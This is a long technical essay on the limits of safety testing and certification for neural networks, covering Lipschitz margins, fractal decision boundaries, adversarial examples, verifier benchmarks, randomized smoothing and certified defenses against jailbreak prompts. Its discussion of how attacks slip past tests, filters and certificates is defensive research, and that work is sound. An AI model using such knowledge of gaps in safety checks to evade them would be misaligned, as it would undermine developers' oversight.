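A finite number of safe tests proves nothing about the inputs in between without some assumption about how the model behaves there. Suppose a model's input is a single number between 0 and 1, and a developer finds the model safe at 10,000 evenly spaced values. Three extra ReLU units are enough to add a narrow spike of unsafe behavior between two of those values without changing the output at any of them, so the tests would not detect it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about robustness tests, which give no guarantee about untested perturbations.

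The missing assumption is regularity, a limit on how irregularly the model's behavior can vary. With a strong assumption, a few tests can establish the model's behavior on many untested inputs. If a developer knew that a model's score was a linear function of 100 input variables plus a constant, 101 well-chosen measurements would determine it everywhere. Neural networks are not that simple, but it is often reasonable to assume a limit on how steeply the score can change.

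### Margin and slope

Let m(x) be the margin of the safe answer at input x: its score minus the score of its strongest competitor. The model is safe where m is positive. A Lipschitz constant L for m is a number such that, for any two inputs x and y,

|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

The margin has to fall from m(x) to zero before the model can become unsafe. It falls by at most L per unit of distance, so the input has to move at least m(x)/L. For example, with a margin of 6 and L = 20, no change shorter than 0.3 can alter the answer. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not increase this distance, because it multiplies both m and L by ten.

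This argument doesn't involve the shape of the boundary, so it holds however rough the boundary is. For example, if the boundary is the outline of the Koch snowflake and m(x) is the signed distance from x to the outline, negative outside, then L = 1, because moving by one unit changes m by at most one. So m/L is exactly the signed distance to a fractal. The bound is also exact for the 11-layer map T, whose slope has absolute value 3^11 wherever it is defined. However, a rough boundary does leave more inputs with a tiny guaranteed distance.

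The argument needs a score that varies continuously. If such a score is positive at one point, it is also positive in some ball around that point. A riddled basin contains no such ball, so the bound can't certify any point in it. This limitation doesn't affect a single pass through a standard network, which computes a continuous score.

In practice, it is hard to find a useful value of L. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that the smallest valid L is hard to compute. Multiplying the limits for the individual layers takes less computation. If each of 20 layers can at most double a difference, the product is about one million. The smallest valid L may be far lower, because the directions that one layer stretches most are rarely the ones that the next layer stretches most.

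Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million weights while limiting how much each layer could amplify a change in its input. A model whose overall bound on amplification was below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly. To match the 39.4% of an ordinary model, the bound had to rise to 10^264. With that bound, a margin of 1 would guarantee safety only within a distance of roughly 10^(−264), far less than the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. The bound was extremely pessimistic. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the model with the 10^264 bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

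A standard transformer has no finite L over its whole embedding space, because its attention layers can become arbitrarily steep as their inputs grow. Other networks can be designed so that no layer increases the distance between two inputs. The list of scores then moves no farther than the input does. Since the margin is the difference between two scores, L is at most √2, or about 1.4. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled image classifiers of this type to between one and two billion weights.

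### Whether failures exist and how often they occur

The bound m/L supports the claim that no failure exists within a certain distance of a tested input. A weaker claim is that a random input within that distance rarely fails. This may be enough if inputs vary by accident, but not if someone is searching for a failure. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, show that the weaker claim can hold when the stronger one is false. They trained networks to tell apart two classes of small images, then used an attack to search for a small change to each image that would alter the network's answer. For each image where the attack succeeded, they also tried 2,000 random changes, up to several times as large as the attack's.

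| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images on which the attack succeeded | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% |
| Of these, images with any random failure, up to 2 times the attack's length | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% |
| Up to 5 times | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% |
| Up to 10 times | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% |

The contrast was sharper for two standard classifiers of larger photographs. Attacks succeeded on 94% and 97% of the images, but random changes up to ten times as large as the attacks altered the answer for only 2.5% and 1.4% of those images.

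A random change spreads over all directions, so very little of it points toward the boundary. Sutton and colleagues proved that if a flat boundary lies at distance ε, a random point within distance δ of the input is across it with probability at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2),

where n is the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, about 16% of random changes up to twice the distance to the boundary cross it. For a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 numbers, the share is below 10^(−192).

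But a flat boundary doesn't fit all of the measurements. At ten times the attack's length, the formula gives at most about one crossing in ten million tries, yet at least one of 2,000 tries crossed the boundary for 40.6% of the CIFAR-10 images. The boundary may curve toward the image, or the attack may have missed closer failures. If the attack overestimated the distance to the boundary by about 60%, a flat boundary would give a similar figure.

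With a fractal boundary, one of the two claims can be true while the other is false, even when the input is a single number. Suppose we swap the safe and unsafe outcomes of the map T, so that its thin intervals are the failures. With 50 layers, about two in a billion inputs between 0 and 1 fail, but 44% of inputs lie within 0.01 of a failure. If the failures had the same total length but formed one interval, only 2% of inputs would be that close. Random testing would almost never find a failure in either case.

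The share of random nearby inputs that fail depends on how much volume the unsafe region occupies, not on how intricate its boundary is. A fractal boundary of zero volume therefore mainly threatens the claim that no nearby input fails.

The same gap appears in text. If a prompt has 200 one-word variants and each independently has a 1% chance of failing, there is an 87% chance that at least one fails. Real failures tend to cluster, as in Heverin's tests of reworded requests, and clustering lowers that figure. *Structure of Classifier Boundaries* (Karr, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) studied a Bayes classifier with discrete inputs and counted an input as part of the boundary if any of its neighbors belonged to another class. The boundary contained as much as 30% of all possible inputs.

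### The cost of testing more densely

Without a useful value of L, a tester might assume that each new input behaves like the nearest tested one. If that tested input is at most ε away, the assumption can fail only for inputs within ε of a boundary. These inputs make up a fraction f(ε) ~ ε^α of the input space, and the tests leave their behavior uncertain.

For the two coupled model neurons that Lamb and Le studied, the boundary has dimension 3.82 in a four-dimensional space, so α is about 0.18. To cut the uncertain share to a tenth, tests must be about 400,000 (10^5.6) times closer together, compared with ten times for a smooth boundary.

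The number of tests needed to cover an input space depends on its dimension. If each test covers a box 0.02 wide, with the tested input at its center, a unit square takes 50 boxes along each side, or 2,500 in total. A 100-dimensional unit cube takes 50^100, or about 10^170. These numbers are the same whether the boundary is flat or fractal.

With evenly spaced tests in n dimensions, halving the spacing takes 2^n times as many. Halving the uncertain share requires reducing the spacing by a factor of 2^(1/α), so the number of tests must grow by a factor of

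2^(n/α).

| Dimensions | Smooth boundary (α = 1) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | about 1 million |
| 10 | about 1,000 | about 1 million | about 10^30 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | about 10^60 | about 10^301 |
| 3,072 | about 10^925 | about 10^1,850 | about 10^9,248 |

In this formula, halving α has the same effect as doubling the dimension. Which matters more in practice depends on the space. A map of two learning rates has only two dimensions, so a smooth boundary would be easy to chart, but a fractal one can make the task infeasible. Images have so many dimensions that dense testing is infeasible even when the boundary is smooth.

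Fractality could still matter for a tester who checks inputs along a single line, such as the path between two prompts, because the line has dimension 1 however many dimensions the full space has.

### Failures close to typical inputs

Failures are also closer to ordinary inputs in high dimensions. Suppose an input consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Its typical length is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. Suppose also that a flat boundary cuts off an unsafe region containing 1% of inputs.

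Whether an input fails depends only on its position along the line perpendicular to the boundary. These positions follow a standard normal distribution, 1% of which lies above 2.33, so the boundary is 2.33 from the center. A typical input is also about 2.3 from the nearest failure, a small fraction of the input's length. If each input had a million numbers, its typical length would be 1,000, but the distance to the nearest failure would still be about 2.3.

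The distance to failures grows only slowly as they become rarer, from about 4.8 at a failure rate of one in a million to about 6.0 at one in a billion.

A flat boundary is the best case because, by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no other unsafe region with the same probability lies farther from the median input. A fractal outline or many scattered patches can only bring failures closer.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applied this reasoning to random noise around a single image. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of the 3,072 pixel values. The typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original, but if the boundary is flat, the nearest error is only 0.23 away.

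Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the errors that an attack found near real images, for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. Most results were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. They conclude that explaining why adversarial examples are so close requires no strange property of the boundary.

One exception was a photograph of a panda. The model classified 0.1% of its noisy copies as "miniature poodle". The flat-boundary formula predicted the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But another attack found an error of a different class only 0.024 away.

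Random tests can miss failures simply because the inputs have many dimensions. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows this for linear classifiers, whose robustness to random noise exceeds their robustness to attacks by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the effect with trained neural networks in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first titled *Adversarial Spheres*. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million new points.

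An attack that moved along the inner sphere nevertheless found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart, so random samples were much farther from each other than they typically were from an error. When the team repeated the experiment with 90 or fewer dimensions, the attack found no errors, although some might still have existed.

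The team also proved a limit that holds for every model. For an error rate μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the value that a standard normal number exceeds with probability μ. An error rate of one in ten million gives about 0.23 in 500 dimensions, close to the measured 0.18.

A second network, with squared units, shows most clearly that this has nothing to do with fractals. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, a perfectly smooth surface given by

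α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation (and these α's are not uncertainty exponents). The ellipsoid separates the spheres perfectly if every coefficient is between 0.59 and 1. When the team trained this network on one million points, it again made no errors on 20 million samples, but most of its coefficients were outside that range. For a typical point, the coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. A point that lies mostly along one wrong axis gets the wrong answer.

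With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect boundary and avoided these failures. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that solves the task almost perfectly, even under attack, from a modest number of examples. Two random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84, so the method can separate the spheres by the distances between points.

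### Categories with intricate borders

Sometimes the boundary between correct answers is itself intricate. A perfect predictor of which solution Newton's method reaches from a given starting point must have a fractal boundary. The same may be true of predicting which of today's weather patterns will lead to a storm in a given city next month. In such cases, some very similar inputs need different answers, however well the network is trained.

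This doesn't explain adversarial images, because people see the same object before and after the change, so the label stays the same and the model's answer is wrong. A complicated category also doesn't always produce a complicated classifier, as with the decision tree trained on the Sierpinski carpet.

One word can determine whether a request is harmful, but that doesn't mean the border between harmful and harmless requests has new detail at every scale. Below the scale of words, people have no judgments for a model to match. A safety filter also doesn't have to follow the true border exactly, because it can block everything within some distance ε of it. This buffer also blocks some harmless requests. If the border were fractal with α = 0.5, halving the share of harmless requests blocked this way would require a buffer only a quarter as wide.

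### Training for a smoother boundary

A more hopeful view is that adversarial examples come from irregularities that better training can smooth out. Training can move failures farther from safe samples. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same accuracy, about 45%. The one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 kept more of its accuracy under larger attacks than the one with a bound of 7,618.8. Paiton and colleagues measured much larger distances to failures with adversarial training.

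But this doesn't show that roughness was the problem. Ford and colleagues also measured the distance from noisy images to the nearest error, and in all five models they tested, it was already close to the isoperimetric limit, which a flat boundary attains. For those images, a smoother boundary with the same error rate could hardly be any farther away. To increase the distance much, the models would have to make fewer errors in noise.

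Adding random noise to the training images has had mixed results. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved resistance to attacks. Sutton and colleagues found that it greatly reduced accuracy without significantly reducing the share of images open to attack. The studies used different networks and measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

Making a classifier more robust to one type of change can also make it less robust to another. On images with severely altered contrast, an ordinary classifier was right 85.7% of the time and an adversarially trained one 55.3%.

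Real data leave more room for improvement than the spheres do. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the images and lay an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The digits vary mainly along a few directions, so errors at the far end of one of these directions can be rare and distant. Smoothing the boundary is therefore a realistic way to improve robustness, but even a completely smooth boundary can lie close to most inputs.

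### The argument that assurance is impossible

*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) argues that no useful neural network can be safe, but the steps of its argument are flawed. A universal approximator is a model that can approximate any continuous function if it is large enough. Yao's "Impossibility Sandwich" is the claim that a network needs more complexity to be useful than it can have and still be safe.

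Yao counts every place where a unit in a ReLU network switches on or off as a potential catastrophe. The slope of the output changes there, but the output is continuous and the answer usually stays the same. For example, 1 + ReLU(x) has a kink at 0 but is positive everywhere.

For smooth networks, the argument relies on a claim, attributed to Hassler Whitney, that almost every smooth function has a dense set of singularities, which are points where the derivative has less than full rank. The singularities of a smooth function form a closed set, and a closed set that is dense includes every point. The claim would therefore make almost every smooth function singular everywhere, but only very special functions, such as constants, are. A singularity also need not be a place of sudden change. The function x² has one at 0, where it is flattest.

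In the numerical part, Yao gives two inconsistent lower bounds on the share of inputs where a perturbation of size δ can cause a catastrophe. As δ shrinks to zero, one bound falls to zero and the other rises to 100%. The second can't be right, because any input that a small perturbation can affect is also at risk from a larger one.

Yao uses the rising limit to calculate the greatest safe complexity for inputs with only two dimensions and gets about 0.00003 weights. He then applies this figure to GPT-4, whose inputs have far more dimensions. The same formula implies that a classifier with three weights that divides a unit square along a straight line would be unstable almost everywhere at δ = 0.001, but less than 0.3% of the square lies within that distance of the line.

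Yao cites adversarial examples as empirical evidence that real tasks are inherently unstable. But adversarial changes to an input usually leave the correct answer unchanged, and flat boundaries in high dimensions produce adversarial examples too. He also concedes that a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe, so catastrophic inputs can exist and still be rare.

If a model with a continuous score gives both safe and unsafe answers in a connected input space, it has a boundary somewhere between them. For inputs close to that boundary, the answer can't be guaranteed to stay the same over a large distance. A developer may still be able to prove that particular regions are safe.

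Another obstacle is computational. In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) model a language model's replies to restricted requests as a learning problem and ask how many mistakes it could make. If a standard conjecture in computer science holds, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the worst-case number of mistakes for every possible set of safe replies. This result does not concern the shape of boundaries, and a particular model might still be easy to analyze. They also see a benefit, because the same difficulty could make it harder for attackers to predictably break a model's safety training.

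## Certificates that cover a whole region

The guaranteed distance m/L is often tiny because the Lipschitz constant L has to hold everywhere. A verifier can do much better by working out what the network does on only one region, such as all images that differ from a photograph by at most one brightness level per pixel. If it succeeds, the result is a certificate, which here means a proof that a property holds for every input in the region.

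### Bounds through the layers

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts from the lowest and highest value of each input and computes lower and upper bounds on the values after each layer. It can lose precision even on one layer of the map T, which computes 3x − 3·ReLU(2x − 1). If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, then 3x is between 1.2 and 1.8, and ReLU(2x − 1) is between 0 and 0.2. From these ranges, the method computes output bounds of 0.6 and 1.8, but the true range is 1.2 to 1.5. The lower bound is too low because the method combines the smallest value of 3x with the largest value of the ReLU term, although no single x produces both. The upper bound is too high because it combines the opposite extremes.

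Linear bound propagation keeps each limit as a formula in x instead of a number. For x between 0.4 and 0.6, ReLU(2x − 1) lies between the lines x − 0.5 and x − 0.4. The output is therefore at least 3x − 3(x − 0.4) = 1.2 and at most 3x − 3(x − 0.5) = 1.5. Both limits are exact here, but in a deep network, every unit that might be on or off adds some error, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

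### Splitting the region

If the calculation shows that the margin of the safe answer is at least 0.3 throughout the region, the proof is complete. If the lower bound is −0.3 instead, the network may fail somewhere in the region, or the bounds may be too loose. Branch and bound, which Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, deals with this by splitting the problem in two and computing new bounds for each part. The verifier can cut the region into smaller boxes, or it can separate the inputs that switch a chosen ReLU unit on from those that switch it off. It keeps splitting until it has proved every part safe or found an input on which the network fails. In exact arithmetic, splitting on ReLU units must end, because the network is linear on any part where every unit is fixed.

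A verifier that sorts a square of inputs into safe and unsafe boxes needs more boxes when the boundary is rough. It can settle a box that misses the boundary once the bounds are tight enough, but some piece of a box that crosses the boundary always stays undecided. The undecided boxes cover the boundary, so as their side ε shrinks, their number grows like ε^(−D), as in box counting, and their total area shrinks like ε^α. Halving the undecided area therefore multiplies the number of boxes by 2^(D/α), which is 2 for a smooth curve, 5.7 for the boundary in Newton's method and about 500,000 for a boundary with α = 0.1. With evenly spaced tests, the factors would be 4, 11 and about a million, so concentrating on the boundary reduces the growth at each halving by only a factor of two.

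A developer usually wants to know only whether one region is entirely safe, so a rough boundary outside that region may not matter. The 11-layer version of T, for example, has 1,024 safe intervals. Linear bounds can prove any one of them safe without splitting it, because within an interval every unit before the last layer is either always on or always off. Proving all the safe inputs safe takes at least 1,024 proofs. The amount of computation needed depends on how large the region is compared with the detail in the network's behavior.

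### Boundary-aware splitting

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use the boundary to decide where to cut. Their method assesses how likely the output is to be safe when the input follows a normal distribution.

The method repeatedly picks the undecided box that a random input is most likely to fall in. It samples points there, favors those whose outputs are close to the safety limit, and fits a regression tree, whose yes-or-no cuts divide the box roughly along the boundary. Linear bounds then show which of the resulting boxes are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If the safe boxes hold 90% of the probability and the unsafe ones 7%, the true probability of a safe output is between 90% and 93%. The samples only guide the cuts, so an unlucky sample can slow the method but can't make the result wrong.

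Li and colleagues tested the method on controllers for aircraft collision avoidance and rocket landing, and report that it ran up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound. They also prove that it eventually reaches any desired precision, because the total volume of the undecided boxes shrinks to zero. The volume also shrinks to zero for a skinny fractal boundary, although this can take far longer than for a smooth one. It would not shrink to zero for a riddled basin.

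Ren and colleagues save time differently, by having their verifier make several splits at once and back up if it has gone further than necessary. This works because the bounds nearly always get tighter as splitting goes on. On 500 problems with small image classifiers, it cut the average time by 17% to 30%. The "verdict boundary" in their title separates the proved and unproved parts of the search and is unrelated to the shape of a decision region.

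Another option is to split the network into smaller components that are faster to verify. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, do this for classifiers and check that the components together agree with the original network near its decision boundary. Language classifiers mostly passed this check, while image classifiers often failed it. Because the method allows slight disagreement, a proof about the components does not automatically hold for the original network.

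### The worst case

Every known method needs a very long search on some networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, which puts it in a large group of problems with no known algorithm that is fast in every case. A fast algorithm for any one of them would yield fast algorithms for all the others. A network with 100 undecided units can require checking up to 2^100 cases, or about 10^30.

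A benchmark from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, shows how verification is connected to other hard problems. It is built from logical formulas such as "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)", and the problem is to determine whether some choice of true and false makes the whole formula true. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn such a formula into a network. Each input is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for one variable. One half of the hidden layer evaluates the formula, and the other half detects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. The network can produce a certain pair of outputs only if the formula can be true, so a verifier that determines whether the network can produce that pair also solves the logic problem.

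These networks have a single hidden layer, so their boundaries have none of the repeated folding that makes T look fractal. The networks are hard to verify because there are so many corners to check. A formula with 100 variables corresponds to a cube with 2^100 corners, and only one might make the formula true. So verification can be intractable even if the boundary is simple. NP-completeness describes the worst case, though, and four of the tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of the benchmark's problems, with up to 100 variables.

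### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN (the name is unrelated to the uncertainty exponent), solved 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU, and adjusts the slopes of the bounds to tighten them. The table gives its results on six sets of problems.

| Network | Weights | Region | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
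|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Boxes around reworded sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers trained to be certifiable | Not reported | Changes of up to 1, 2 or 8 brightness levels | 27 | 11 | 22 |
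| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1 brightness level | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between 1 and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier settled every problem for VGG-16 but only 61.5% of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. This is partly because the organizers of the transformer benchmark had removed the problems that a basic method could already solve. The transformers also contain attention layers, whose products and softmax functions are harder to bound than ReLU units.

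Training can make networks easier to verify, but it lowers their accuracy. The fourth row of the table comes from networks trained for certification. With changes of up to two brightness levels, one of them classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a verifier could prove 66.0% both correct and robust. With changes of up to eight levels, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. A wider version of the first network had a higher accuracy of 85.4% but a lower certified accuracy of 60.3%. For that network, 14.3% of verification attempts timed out after 1,000 seconds, so some of the uncertified images may also be robust.

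### Testing the verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. If it wrongly reports that a network fails, anyone can expose the error by running the network on the supposed counterexample. A wrong proof is harder to detect, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't show that none exists.

At VNN-COMP 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. Nobody produced a counterexample to any of the 200, so ACT received full marks. But the organizers of that benchmark had filtered out most of the problems with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

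Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, avoid this uncertainty by building networks that are safe by construction. One design pairs ReLU units, such as ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(0.1 − x). At least one of the two is always 0.1 or more. For x between −1 and 1, however, each unit can be zero, and a verifier that treats them separately has to allow for both being zero at once. It can't prove that the larger one is positive until it splits the region. Adding more pairs makes the problem harder without changing the right answer. In another design, they compute the exact distance to the nearest failure and test the verifier on a region that stops just short of it.

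With these networks, Troxell and colleagues found a bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers. In the long term, the competition's organizers aim to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. This would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition and was built in two months with an AI coding tool. Vibecheck had no incorrect results, but like any verifier that has only passed tests, it could still have bugs.

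### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation requires access to the weights and takes more computation as the network grows, while randomized smoothing only requires running the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the usual form of the smoothing guarantee. For an input x, the method has four steps.

1. Make many copies of x and add Gaussian noise to each, with standard deviation σ in every input value.
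2. Run the network on all the copies. The most common answer becomes the answer of the smoothed system.
3. Repeat this with fresh noise, and use the new counts to calculate p, a lower confidence bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer.
4. If p is above 1/2, certify that the answer stays the same for every change to x shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p).

As before, Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. Reaching p = 0.99 with 99.9% confidence takes 688 noisy copies if all of them get the same answer. The radius grows slowly as copies are added, and 100,000 unanimous copies raise it only to 1.9.

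The formula comes from the worst case for how soon the majority could disappear as x moves. Suppose 99% of the noisy copies get the answer "cat". The majority disappears fastest if the "cat" region ends at a flat boundary and x moves straight toward it. That boundary is 2.326σ from x, so 91% of the copies are still on the "cat" side after x moves σ, and exactly half are after it moves 2.326σ. For a region of any other shape that contains 99% of the copies, x can move at least that far in any direction before the majority disappears.

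The guarantee therefore holds even if the network's boundary is fractal, and it would also hold for a riddled basin. Noise averages the outcomes over a neighborhood, so the share q(x) of noisy copies of x that get a given answer changes smoothly with x, however intricate the region is. This smoothness lets Φ⁻¹(q(x)) serve as the margin, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Dividing the margin by this bound gives the certified radius.

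But the certificate covers only the smoothed system. In the 50-layer version of T where the thin intervals are the failures, those intervals are so rare that with σ = 0.05 practically no noisy copy lands on one, and the smoothed system answers "safe" everywhere. The original network still fails on every one of them. To benefit from the guarantee, a developer has to deploy the smoothed system, which means running the network many times for each answer and accepting whatever accuracy it loses on noisy inputs. Smoothing also gives wrong answers wherever the correct answer varies within the range of the noise, such as when the task is to predict the outcome of Newton's method near a braid.

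### Smoothing text

Gaussian noise suits images, but prompt attacks on language models change whole tokens. Smoothing methods for text therefore delete or alter parts of the prompt at random. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) certifies that a verdict of "safe" or "harmful" will stay the same under a limited number of token edits. Its method makes many shortened copies of the prompt, each with a random selection of the tokens that carry the meaning, then classifies the copies and takes the majority verdict.

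An edit can influence only the copies that include the edited token. If the method keeps 10 of 100 tokens, about 58% of the copies contain none of five edited tokens, so those edits can change the verdicts on at most 42% of the copies. If at least 95% of the copies of a prompt get the verdict "harmful", at least 53% still do after any five edits, and the majority verdict stands. Six edits could overturn it. Keeping fewer tokens would protect against more edits, but it also makes the prompt harder to classify. Because the certificate counts individual token edits, it would not protect against someone who rewrites the whole request.

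An earlier method, SmoothLLM, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and follows the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the probability that this defense works. If each of 11 copies independently defeats the attack with probability 0.8, the majority does so with probability 98.8%. The formula assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the attacker's added text have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), real attacks rarely behave this way, and their success rate instead falls exponentially as more characters change, without reaching zero. The paper replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that the attack then fails with probability at least 1 − ε. This makes the certificate more realistic, but its numbers come from measurements of known attacks, and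 a new kind of attack may be harder to disrupt.

### What has a certificate in language models

The sentence classifiers in the competition are about as close as exact verification has come to deciding whether a request is safe. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the versions. The verifier had to prove that a small network classified every point in the box correctly. It found counterexamples in 61% of the boxes, though most points in a box don't correspond to any sentence. Even when a proof succeeds, a new rewording can fall outside the box, and the proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers.

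*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses bounds to test whether GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, keeps the same next token under small changes to the embeddings. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples. The method estimates part of the error and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor of 2. A factor of 1.5 would have certified 54%, but some certificates were wrong with that factor. A factor of 2 produced no errors in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is good evidence that the factor is large enough, but a proof would have to derive it instead of choosing it by experiment.

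Most other work on language models only bounds how often something goes wrong. For a given prompt, one can sample many replies and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of a harmful one. If none of 1,000 replies is harmful, the 99% interval runs from 0 to 0.53%. A lower bound of zero isn't informative, so *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) steers generation toward harmful replies and corrects for the steering, which gives a higher but still valid lower bound.

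*BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed limits for each prompt separately, then samples prompts at random to estimate what share are risky. Its privacy test certified five models as unsafe, showing with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in the distribution were risky for each model.

*C-SafeGen* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the risk that a model with a given set of safeguards will produce unsafe text. It can also select the sets of safeguards that keep this risk below a chosen level. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies a model that judges whether another model's replies are safe.

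| Source | What the certificate limits | Inputs it covers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | Changes in the next token | Small changes to the embeddings of given texts | Depends on an empirical safety factor |
| *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* | Changes in a verdict of safe or harmful | A limited number of token edits to one prompt | Chosen in advance |
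| *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* | Probability of a harmful reply | One prompt | 99% |
| *BEAVER* | Share of risky prompts | A distribution, from 300 random prompts per task | 95% and 99% |
| *C-SafeGen* | Risk of unsafe text | New requests like those used for calibration | Chosen in advance |
| *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* | Error rate of a safety judge | One model and one distribution of prompts | Chosen in advance |

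The last three certificates concern random prompts from a distribution, so they would hold whether the decision boundary is flat or fractal. But they allow some failures, and they no longer apply if the conditions change. The certificate for safety judges is valid only while the model's weights, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the way it chooses tokens and the distribution of prompts stay the same. If a change to any of these alters the certified distribution, the developer has to compute the certificate again.

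### Balls around a model's weights

Developers keep changing their models, so a certificate that stays valid under small changes to the weights would be useful. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) proposes one by applying the margin argument to weights instead of inputs. If a model is safe by a margin m in a fixed set of situations, every model whose weights lie within a ball of radius m/L around the original weights is also safe in those situations, where L now bounds the change in behavior per unit of change in the weights. A system that modifies itself could accept any update inside this ball without further tests. To go further, it would run the full safety check again and draw a new ball around its new weights.

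For small networks that steer simulated robots, Scrivens could prove a value of L. The balls were very small, with a radius of 0.009 for a controller with 84 weights and 0.00003 for one with 17,408. In random tests, every set of weights tried inside the balls was safe.

No one has proven a usable value of L for a large language model. For Qwen2.5-7B, Scrivens estimated L by changing the weights slightly and measuring the effect, which gave a ball of radius 0.011. During 200 steps of fine-tuning, 158 updates stayed inside the current ball. The other 42 each triggered a new safety check, which the model always passed. In total, the weights moved 234 times the radius of one ball.

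An estimate like this can easily be too low, because the measurements may miss the directions or places where behavior changes fastest. Scrivens multiplied his estimate by a safety factor of 5. But for the controller with 17,408 weights, the proven limit was about 770 times the estimate, and the true value could be anywhere between the largest measured effect and the proven limit. An estimate also failed in one of five runs of an experiment with a simulated arm that had to avoid obstacles, and that run accepted six unsafe updates in 400 checks.

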